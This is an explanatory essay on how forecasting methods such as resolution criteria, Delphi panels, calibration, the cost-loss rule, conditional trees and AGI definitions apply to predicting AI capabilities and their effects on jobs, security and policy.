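# How forecasting methodology applies to advanced AI and its effects on society

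## What a forecast is and how one is made

Forecasting means making statements about what nobody yet knows, usually so that somebody can plan. Meteorologists forecast rain, companies forecast sales and finance ministries forecast tax receipts. Forecasting is also a field of research. According to *Forecasting Principles* (Green, Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), the field has advanced since about 1980 mainly by testing competing methods on the same problems and comparing their errors.

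Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) go back at least to 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey he had taken after a lecture. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) counted twelve major surveys of experts and non-experts since 2006. AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do and how those systems will affect jobs, economies and public safety. Both tasks require the same basic tools as sales forecasting.

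### The parts of a forecast

A forecast is a statement about a future outcome, with a date or period and a stated degree of uncertainty. Forecasters call the outcome the target. Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for judging whether and how the forecast came true.

People who agree that "AI will soon replace customer-service staff" may expect different things. One may expect AI systems to be able to handle a typical call, another may expect companies to install them, and a third may expect employment to fall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate stages, and the claim could refer to any of them. The claim also doesn't give a date or say how likely the change is.

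A checkable version might read: "There is a 30% probability that the US government's count of customer service representatives for May 2029 will be at least 25% below its count for May 2025." The target is now a published number, and the date and the uncertainty are explicit. To complete the resolution criteria, the forecaster has to specify which official table to use, whether to use the first published figure or a later revision, and how to resolve the forecast if statisticians redefine the occupation. A forecast can also give a range, called a prediction interval, such as an 80% probability that the change will lie between a fall of 40% and a rise of 5%.

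The rewritten sentence no longer mentions AI. Employment could fall by a quarter because companies moved their call centres abroad, and the forecast would still come true. Someone who wants to know about AI's part in the fall needs a further target, such as the share of calls that automated systems resolve without a person.

### From problem to use

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School edited *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), a handbook in which 40 specialists summarized research on each kind of forecasting method. His chapter *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* condensed the material into 139 principles, arranged by stage: formulate the problem, obtain information, choose methods, apply them, evaluate them, and use the forecast.

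Formulating the problem starts with identifying the decision that the forecast will inform. Armstrong sees no economic reason to make a forecast if no decision depends on it. He also advises decision makers to agree beforehand on what they will do at different forecast values. He cites hospital administrators who had no such agreement and ignored bed-need forecasts they disliked. *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from the OTexts online forecasting textbook, describes formulating the problem as often the hardest step. For AI, this means naming the decision, such as whether a ministry should pay for retraining, before choosing a test score or an employment figure to predict.

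In the second stage, obtaining information, the forecaster needs data that match the situation and sources with nothing to gain from a particular answer. Where no such source exists, Armstrong suggests combining sources with different biases. Someone forecasting AI has to ask who measured a system's performance, because developers publish many of the scores for the systems they sell.

Armstrong prefers quantitative methods wherever relevant data exist, and simple methods until evidence favours more complex ones. Someone forecasting AI should first check that the data describe the target and not a stand-in that is easier to count, such as spending on computer chips.

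He recommends using experts who differ in what they know, writing down the reasons for every judgement, and combining several forecasts by a rule fixed in advance. Across 30 comparisons, combined forecasts had on average 12.5% less error than the typical single method. When uncertainty is high, he also advises "conservative" forecasts, which stay close to recent values or past frequencies. AI forecasters should be careful with that advice, because AI changes fast and plans based on a forecast of little change may leave people dangerously unprepared for harm.

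Evaluating a forecasting method means testing it on outcomes that were not used to build it and comparing its accuracy with that of at least one reasonable alternative. A curve's close fit to past data is poor evidence that it will fit future data. In AI forecasting, evaluation involves publishing dated forecasts and later checking whether they were more accurate than a simple rule such as "the recent trend continues".

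The last stage is using the forecast. Armstrong wants forecasters to present intervals and assumptions along with the central figure, and to check afterwards how decision makers used them all. Someone who forecasts AI should state, for example, the rate of investment they assumed, so that readers can tell when the forecast no longer applies.

Armstrong graded the evidence for each of these principles. He found strong empirical support for quantitative methods and for simplicity, but he mostly cites common sense for the advice on tying forecasts to decisions. Much of the evidence comes from sales, economic series and personnel selection, where outcomes are frequent and numerous, so applying it to AI assumes that it transfers. When Armstrong showed early versions of the principles to practitioners and academics, they agreed with the vast majority but reported that few were followed in practice.

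### Statistical, judgmental and hybrid methods

In their guide to choosing a forecasting method, Green and colleagues first ask whether enough objective data exist to analyse. If so, a statistical method can derive the forecast from the data by a stated rule or model. The simplest is extrapolation, which extends a past trend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from the 1995 AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suited the method unusually well because one rating scale covers both people and programs, and three decades of data existed. Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it, and the errors can be large if that assumption is wrong.

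A judgmental method derives the forecast from people's stated beliefs. Suppose five specialists estimate the probability that AI will handle most calls to a bank by 2029, and their answers are 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%. The forecaster might report the median, 40%.

The Delphi method, which began at RAND, gives this kind of questioning more structure. Experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers and arguments, and they revise their own answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers. Anonymity is meant to reduce group pressure, so that senior or insistent members have less sway than in a meeting. The limited evidence favours Delphi. Green and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups were more accurate than unstructured groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two inconclusive.

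Hybrid methods use both data and judgement. A forecaster might extrapolate scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) and ask specialists whether anything will change the trend, such as scores coming close to 100%. The order of these steps matters because people can easily adjust a forecast they dislike towards one they prefer. Armstrong recommends that experts supply inputs to the model rather than revise its results, and Green and colleagues want any adjustments written down before the experts see the model's forecast.

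The RAND report covers methods based on judgement, such as expert surveys and prediction markets (where people trade contracts on outcomes), and methods based on data, such as trend extrapolation. It also covers "compute-centric" models, which tie AI progress to the computing power that developers use and generally need both judgement and data.

### Base rates and calibration

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases. Suppose the question is whether AI systems will match human scores on a new benchmark within three years of its release. If they did so on 12 of 20 similar earlier benchmarks, the base rate is 60%, and a forecaster can start there before asking what is unusual about the new one. The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable. Counting only science tests might raise it to 80%, and adding tests of robots might lower it to well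 below half. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, has no past cases. The forecaster has to use a different class, perhaps earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, and others may reasonably reject that choice.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70% to each of twenty events and about fourteen happen, she is well calibrated. If only ten happen, she was overconfident. Accuracy also requires telling likely cases from unlikely ones, since a forecaster can be well calibrated just by quoting the base rate every time. Scoring formulas take account of both.

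People tend to be overconfident. Armstrong reports that groups in ordinary meetings typically give intervals that are too narrow. He concludes from a review of 16 studies that listing reasons why the forecast might be wrong reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Frequent, explicit feedback also helps. Weather forecasters get it daily, but someone forecasting the state of AI in 2040 will wait years for any.

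### A Delphi study of AI forecasting

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi process to ask specialists what research the field should prioritize, and the difficulty of checking AI forecasts ranked highest. They did not use the process to forecast AI progress itself. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2021) published a journal version in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

The researchers invited 32 people, most with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered: five from academia, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. The first round consisted of four open questions, including which research questions and which methods deserved priority. Four facilitators merged overlapping answers into lists and circulated them for anonymous discussion, which produced two minor comments. Twelve of the fifteen then rated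 the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The mean ratings for four of the questions are below, with the number of people who rated each in brackets.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 (8) | 3.84 (8) |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 (8) | 3.34 (7) |
| Which questions and targets matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 (11) | 3.83 (9) |
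| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 (9) | 2.13 (9) |
| Average over all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

Part of the validation problem is whether near-term progress can test a long-term forecast before its date arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count anything beyond five years as long-term and note that most existing forecasts of that length were too imprecise to check. The panel rated long-term forecasting the least feasible of all the questions. The meaning of that rating is not quite clear, because a rater could have thought either that long-term forecasting does not work or that nobody can find out whether it does.

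Hybrid methods were rated the most important, at 4.52 against an average of 3.64. Extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance and was also among the most feasible methods, at 4.40. Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete on accuracy, scored only 2.99 for importance, and calibration training came last at 2.79. The low score for tournaments is surprising given that validation ranked first, because tournaments are one of the few ways to accumulate scored forecasts. The raters may have thought tournaments were suited only to short-term questions, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

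The panel is too small to support a fine ranking. The eight ratings for validation have a standard deviation of 0.74, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.26, about three times the gap between first and second place. The low feasibility rating for long-term forecasting is more reliable because it is 1.2 points below the average. The lead of hybrid methods is based on very few people, and the paper gives their number as six in one place, five in another, and two in a footnote.

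Twelve raters can be enough for a Delphi panel, since Armstrong considers between 5 and 20 experts sufficient. The panel's composition is more worrying, because all 17 people who did not respond had published on the subject, while five of the 15 who did respond had not. Those five worked on forecasting platforms, so practitioners probably had more than their share of influence. Participants could also skip items, so each score comes from a different small group of people. They rated only once, although seeing the others' scores and reconsidering is central to the usual Delphi procedure. The organisers also mistakenly left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" out of the rating round, so it has no score.

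## Deciding what an AI forecast is for

Regulators, safety teams at AI developers, labour ministries and investors make different decisions about AI, so they need different forecasts, and a forecast of the year AGI arrives gives none of them the figure they need. A regulator who needs two years to write and pass a rule wants to know whether a capability is likely to arrive sooner than that. A safety team has to finish its safeguards before a model can help someone build a weapon, so it needs dates for that capability, including early dates that are unlikely but possible. A labour ministry needs the pace of job loss, because if it can retrain 50,000 people a year, it may cope with 200,000 lost jobs spread over five years but not over one. An investor needs a forecast of revenue, which may come from products far short of human-level ability.

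Users also need forecasts in different forms. *Predictability past, predictability present* (Smith, 2006) describes three people who use weather forecasts. Charlie, a building contractor, needs only the probability of frost tonight to decide whether to pour concrete. Charles trades contracts whose value depends on the number of cold days in a month, so he needs a probability for each possible number. Charlotte generates electricity from gas and wind, and she worries about several cold days in a row, when British law diverts gas from industry to households. Daily probabilities aren't enough for her, because if each of four days has a 10% chance of being cold, the chance that all four are cold could be 10% or almost zero.

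Suppose forecasters tell a labour ministry that each of four occupations has a 10% chance of mass layoffs next year. If the four risks are independent, the chance that all of them happen together is 1 in 10,000. If one new AI system would cause all four, the chance is close to 10%, and the ministry should plan for it.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple model for turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to the early twentieth century. A user can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, an unprotected user loses pL on average, so protection is worth buying when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

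Suppose a company can spend $2 million to secure its systems against an AI-run cyberattack next year that would cost it $20 million. The ratio of the cost of protection to the loss (C/L) is 2/20, so the company should pay for protection if the probability of an attack is above 10%.

| Probability of attack | Cost of protection | Expected loss without protection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
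| 8% | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | Do not protect |
| 12% | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | Protect |
| 30% | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | Protect |

The company keeps its original choice if a forecaster raises her estimate from 12% to 30%, but reverses it if she lowers the estimate to 8%. The reversal gains the company only $0.4 million on average, because the two options cost nearly the same when the probability is near the threshold.

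Many real users have low thresholds. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. These users should often take precautions against events that probably won't happen. Richardson adds that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's costs and losses. A forecaster who says only that she "does not expect" a dangerous AI capability by 2028 has applied a threshold of roughly 50% for every user. She would help more users by publishing the probability.

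The threshold is very small when the possible loss is very large. If the attack would cost $20 billion, the company should buy its $2 million protection at any probability above 0.01%, and nobody can reliably tell that probability from one ten times smaller. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that, taken to extremes, the view that underpreparing for AGI is worse than overpreparing can justify almost any precautionary spending. The report also lists harms from precaution that are easy to leave out of C, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups and research that nobody pursues.

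Richardson notes that the model assumes users can express the consequences as numbers and care only about their average expense over many cases. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $20 million should protect itself at a probability below 10%. He suggests replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. The model also assumes that protection works completely. If the security upgrade would prevent only half of the damage, it would save $10 million and the threshold would rise to 20%, so the company should decline the upgrade at a probability of 12%.

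### What a forecast is worth

A forecast is worth the money it saves by changing decisions. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, made value to users one of his three criteria for a good forecast. In the example, a company that believes the probability of an attack is 12% buys protection for $2 million. With a perfect forecast, it would buy protection only when an attack was coming, and would pay an average of $0.24 million (12% of $2 million). That would save it $1.76 million on average, so no forecast can be worth more than that to this company. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach on Deciding when a Sophisticated Forecasting Technique is Needed* advises working out the cost of uncertainty in this way before buying an expensive forecasting model.

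Suppose the company can commission a study of attackers' AI tools. There is a 20% chance that the results will raise the probability of attack to 28% and an 80% chance that they will lower it to 8%. The average of the possible results is still 12%, as it must be if 12% was an honest estimate. The company will buy protection only if the result is 28%, so its expected expense is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.6, or $1.68 million. The study saves $0.32 million. Richardson measures value as a share of the saving from perfect information:

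V = (expense without the forecast − expense with it) ÷ (expense without the forecast − expense with a perfect one)

Here V is 0.32/1.76, or about 18%.

Suppose the company is instead offered a study of past attacks that has a 2% chance of raising the probability to 61% and a 98% chance of lowering it to 11%. The company would buy protection in either case, so the study is worth nothing to it, even though one of the possible results would be very surprising.

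The same forecast can be more valuable to some users than to others. Richardson studied yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users whose C/L (the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent) was about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts benefited a much wider range of users because each user could choose the probability threshold at which to act. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, uses the same approach to assess forecasts for users with different thresholds.

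These calculations assume ideal users. *What is the true value of forecasts?* argues that traditional models give a best case and cannot show what real users gain. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, allow for people who ignore warnings. If people act on a warning with probability q, its expected benefit is q(pL − C). At a 30% probability of attack, a warning saves the company an average of $4 million if managers always act on it and $2 million if they act half the time.

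Some forecasters doubt that their work changes many decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner's essay, says that people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds forecasting, like to read forecasts but struggle to use them in decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argues that forecasting has not proved very useful and that the movement should stop paying for it. Both essays rely heavily on personal experience, so they are weak evidence about how often forecasts change decisions.

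### Conditional forecasts

Unlike the company in the example, governments rarely know what protection would achieve. Suppose a licensing rule for AI would cost $2 billion, a serious AI accident would cost $20 billion, and the chance of an accident without the rule is 20%. If the rule would lower the chance to 19%, it would save only $0.2 billion on average, which is less than it costs. If it would lower the chance to 8%, it would save $2.4 billion and be worth adopting. To decide, officials need an estimate of the chance of an accident with the rule as well as without it.

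They need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a stated event or action occurs. Here, that means one probability of an accident with the rule and another without it. An unconditional forecast can't supply either, because it blends the two according to how likely the forecaster thinks the rule is to pass. The RAND report suggests that decision makers have underused forecasts partly for this reason, and it recommends asking how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, produces conditional forecasts to find the most promising policies.

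Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as estimates of cause and effect. Governments are more likely to pass a strict rule after alarming evidence. A forecaster might therefore give a 25% chance of an accident if the rule passes and 15% if it doesn't, while also believing that the rule would reduce the danger. To estimate the rule's effect, she has to compare futures that are equally dangerous when the government decides. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because the rule either passes or doesn't, so only one of the two forecasts can be compared with an outcome.

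### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts can also help people choose which near-term events to watch when the outcome they care about is decades away. *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), tested a way to find such events. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were highly accurate. In about an hour, each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. Most interviews worked through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The answers formed a tree of events, each making extinction more or less likely. The researchers turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters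 then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give extinction if it did or did not happen.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how far the answers would move a person's belief, on average. They call this the "value of information". If U is the ultimate outcome and c is the event in the question, the formula is:

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

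P(U|c) is the probability of the outcome if the event happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the new probability is a and the old one is b, D equals a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. A question scores highly if its answer could change the person's belief a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. The researchers then divided the question's score by the score of a question that would reveal the outcome itself. The final percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

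The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. A question about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing their assets or stopping them from voting, scored 3.55%, and one about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. For comparison, the best of the ten AI questions with the most forecasters from two forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Even so, the superforecasters expected the best question to remove less than 10% of their uncertainty.

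The comparison only weakly supports the interview method. Eight people made the ratings, often spending less than a minute on each forecast, and the platforms had never tried to select questions for this purpose. The scores measure how people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they will until the questions start to resolve in 2030. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can now forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the probability of extinction under each answer.

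The ranking also depends on who is asked. Superforecasters in the study, who were fairly sceptical of extinction risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The specialists, most of whom put the risk above 10%, placed more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers could make AI systems behave as intended. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from a separate FRI project, reports a similar split between concerned and sceptical participants. A government that wants to monitor AI risk should take questions from both groups, since an event that persuades one group may barely change the other's views.

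A high score doesn't make a question useful for a particular decision. On the FRI scale, the company's study of attackers' tools would score about 7% and its study of past attacks about 4%. That 4% would have ranked second among the questions that FRI compared with those from the platforms, yet the study of past attacks could not change what the company does. FRI's measure is good for finding out what would change people's minds. Someone choosing between actions should also check whether any plausible answer would move the probability across the threshold.

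### Waiting and reassessment triggers

Decision makers can often wait for a better forecast. *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) criticises the usual cost-loss treatment of hurricane preparations for ignoring the value of waiting for updates, and instead treats the problem as a sequence of linked decisions. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2021) applies a decide-or-wait rule to real temperature forecasts and finds that it leads to better decisions than three simpler rules in most settings. The rule requires an estimate of how the forecast may change.

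Suppose the company can wait six months for the study of attackers' tools, and no attack can happen before then. If protection will still cost $2 million, waiting is better, because its expected expense is $1.68 million. If waiting means a rushed installation that costs $4 million, the threshold rises to 20% and the expected expense of waiting becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.6, or $2.08 million. The company should then act now, as it should if protection takes so long to install that waiting would leave it unprotected.

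Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when people can adjust their decisions as information arrives. For AI policy, their analysis suggests that the answer depends on how quickly and easily people can respond. A government that has to pass a law needs a longer-range forecast than a company that can switch off an AI service in an hour.

The RAND report proposes reassessment triggers, which are observable developments that should make decision makers reconsider their plans. Examples include AI systems completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. The 50% trigger must be defined more precisely before anyone can use it, because the share could refer to tasks, working hours or spending.

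The report recommends basing different policies on different evidence. Security agencies should watch for demonstrated capabilities before developers release a model, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Labour ministries can respond to observed job losses and changes in wages and productivity.

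A trigger is useful only if the time between the trigger and the harm is longer than the time needed to notice, decide and act. Suppose a labour ministry will expand retraining once unemployment among customer-service staff reaches 8%. Statisticians publish the figure three months late, officials spend three months reviewing it, and the new training places take two years to create. The extra retraining therefore starts 30 months after unemployment reaches 8%. If most of the layoffs happen within 18 months of that point, many workers will wait at least a year for a place.

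The ministry could use an earlier sign, such as the share of calls that companies handle without staff. Earlier signs produce more false alarms, but if the ministry's threshold is 10%, it can accept up to nine false alarms for each real one. Charlotte, in Smith's example, makes a similar choice when she fills her gas tanks several times a year for cold spells that may not come.

The ministry could also set up support programmes in advance. The RAND report says that unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to set up and must exist before displacement begins. The ministry could therefore use observed job losses as a trigger for paying out, but waiting for them before building the programmes would be too late. The report also acknowledges that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of its proposed preparations may not be ready.

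The report warns against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown difficult benchmarks without dramatic changes in policy, and people dispute what a threshold means when a system crosses it. Another possible reason for the lack of response is that nobody had agreed beforehand what to do. Armstrong's advice to settle actions in advance seems better, at least for small and reversible steps. A government could commit to a review within 30 days and to funding the first stage of a response, and leave larger measures to judgement.

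### Purpose and bias

Starting from a decision may bias a forecast. A ministry that wants a larger retraining budget can commission a forecast of jobs lost but not of jobs created. A forecaster who fears the consequences of inaction, and knows her client will act at a probability of 10%, can report 12% when she believes 8%.

The usual view is that a forecast's purpose should determine which question it answers, but not the probability it gives. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts, gives a mathematical reason for this. The true probability leads to the lowest avoidable expense at every cost-loss ratio. A wrong probability costs users money only when it leads them to act differently than they would with the true one. In one of the paper's test settings, simple averaging produced an expense of 0.182 at a ratio of 0.2, where the minimum was 0.165, but at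 a ratio of 0.5 it did as well as any rule in the comparison.

A forecaster therefore doesn't need to adjust her probability for a client with a lot to lose, because the client's threshold already reflects the loss. If she believes the probability is 8% but reports 12%, the company spends $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.6 million.

This addresses the worry about shaded probabilities, but it doesn't help with the ministry that asked only about jobs lost. Even an honest, accurate forecast of that figure would give a one-sided picture of employment. Officials can reduce the problem by publishing the decision and the target before anyone makes an estimate, and by letting opponents of the policy add their own questions.

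## Defining an AI capability so that a forecast can be checked

Officials who publish a forecasting target before anyone makes an estimate still have to word it so that strangers will later agree on whether it came true. They can borrow definitions of employment from a statistics office, but they usually have to write their own for AI capabilities because no statistics office measures what AI systems can do.

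The political scientist Allan Dafoe listed six requirements for a good forecasting target in his 2018 research agenda on AI governance.

### Six requirements for a target

Dafoe wants a target to be relevant, meaning that it points to something important for the economy, security or further progress in AI. One of his examples is a capability that would threaten the jobs of a large group of people.

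A target should also be an accurate indicator of the important event. If E is the event and Y is AI systems reaching the target, then P(Y|E) and P(not Y|not E) should both be close to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems can now do most customer-service work, and her target is a score of 90% on a test of recorded calls. If 95% of systems with the ability reach that score and only 5% of systems without it do, a passing score raises her probability from 20% to 83%. If developers can train for the test, so that half of the systems without the ability also pass, a passing score raises her probability only to 32%.

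A forecast's target must be well specified. Dafoe borrows a check from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without first asking what it means. An objective measure is the simplest way to pass, but Dafoe also accepts a judgement if different judges would probably agree. *hurtling through 2026*, an essay that reviews predictions about AI, contains a target that fails this check. The target requires an AI system to write a text adventure game with ten hours of play that the essayist considers as good as a particular favourite, so the clairvoyant would have to know the essayist's taste.

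The target should be one that forecasters are unsure AI systems will reach soon. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information on average if the chance of a yes is 50%, but only 0.08 bits if the chance is 1%. Dafoe adds that a target everyone else has dismissed is still worth including for anyone who gives it an intermediate probability.

His remaining requirements concern what forecasters can learn from the targets as a set. Accurate forecasts of near-term targets should be evidence of skill at forecasting long-term ones, which is more likely if the same causes drive both. The targets also shouldn't repeat one another, and together they should cover the different routes to the important event.

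A target that satisfies one of these requirements often does badly on another. The amount of computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than what the model can do, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a crude threshold, because the same amount can produce different capabilities and developers may stay just below the threshold. The claim "AI can do most office work" matters to millions of people, but nobody could say on what day it became true.

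An exact target is also easier to game. Organisers can keep the test questions secret to prevent this, but outsiders then have to trust the organisers. A safety team may also badly need to know the probability of a disaster next year. If that probability is 2%, the outcome will probably teach forecasters very little. The team can still ask the question, and use others with more uncertain answers to find out whose forecasts to trust.

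### Capability, deployment and social change

RAND's three stages begin at different times. The capability stage begins when the first system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when companies put the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects matters such as productivity, employment or national security on a large scale.

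RAND gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both could be right if the first AGI appeared in a laboratory in 2029 and businesses then needed more than 15 years to reorganise their work around it. Electricity took even longer to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted it.

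The two predictions are compatible only if the gap is that long, and RAND lists reasons to doubt it. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. Asking the computer scientist and the economist for both dates would show whether they disagree. If the computer scientist expects mass layoffs in 2032, they disagree about how fast businesses change.

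Each stage also poses a different problem for resolving a forecast. Outsiders may not learn of a capability until months after it is achieved, so the forecaster has to choose between the date of the achievement and the date of the announcement. Deployment figures depend on what companies disclose. Employment figures are published regularly, but they also reflect causes other than AI, such as call centres moving abroad.

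### What people mean by AGI

According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers felt around the turn of the century that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" because they wanted to return to broadly capable machines. A forecast needs a way to tell when such a machine has been built, which their purpose didn't require.

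RAND collects eight definitions. The last column below lists questions that somebody would have to settle before using each one to resolve a forecast.

| Definition | What AI must do | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level | Which tasks count, and how many are "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human | Who is typical, and whether physical work counts |
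| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Who is best at each task |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory | Whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in AI |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods | How much human help is too much |
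| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all AI research and development | How to divide the credit between staff and systems |
| Automated science | Do original research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | Which discoveries count |
| Transformative AI | Change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | How much of the change is due to AI, and how long to wait before judging |

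The definitions differ in what share of work AI must do, which people it must match and whether anything has to happen outside a laboratory. Even the same term can be defined in different ways. RAND describes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. A system could meet the second definition years before the first.

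The share of work alone can make a large difference. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided the term AGI and asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems could do given percentages of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected an even chance of reaching 50% of tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The last nine percentage points took as long as the first ninety. (Wording matters too: an earlier survey got medians of 45 and 120 years from two questions that were meant to be logically equivalent.)

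A percentage of paid tasks is hardly easier to check than "human-level", even though it looks more precise, because nobody has a complete list of those tasks. The researchers had to ask respondents to estimate even the current share, and the median answer was 21.5%.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no metric existed for progress towards HLMI and that the methods psychologists use to measure human intelligence did not apply to AI. But in 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such methods into a scale on which 100% means AGI. According to RAND, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Forecasts of AGI can be checked against this scale, but the total score can mislead. Because the scale gives ten areas equal weight, a system with perfect scores in nine and no long-term memory would reach 90%, even though it might be unable to hold down an ordinary job.

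The choice of definition can affect policy. In 2024 exercises that RAND describes, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting platform Metaculus tried to replace the definition with a list of tests. On 18 January 2020 it opened a question called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, which it later renamed to ask about the first "weakly general" system. A single system has to pass four tests:

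- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to in a sentence.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
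- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also can't be a bundle of separate programs. Metaculus suggests that the system should be able to explain its answers on the SAT or report on its progress through the game.

The question requires one system to meet every criterion. By early 2026 some people thought the list was nearly complete, but they were counting results from different systems. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that GPT-3 had met the Winograd criterion, GPT-4 the SAT criterion and GPT-4.5 the Turing criterion, leaving only the Atari game. A newer model could probably meet all three of those criteria, though somebody would have to show it.

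The SAT criterion is hard to verify because developers rarely publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten exams. The Turing criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs, so people have to decide what test would be equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine. A casual five-minute chat with an untrained judge would be much easier to pass.

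Even the original contest was an imperfect standard. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* cites the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who proposed five principles for prizes meant to encourage progress and argued that the Loebner Prize did not meet them all. One principle is that judges should follow the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. This is risky for a forecast, though it may be sensible for a prize, because forecasters then have to predict how the judges will interpret that spirit.

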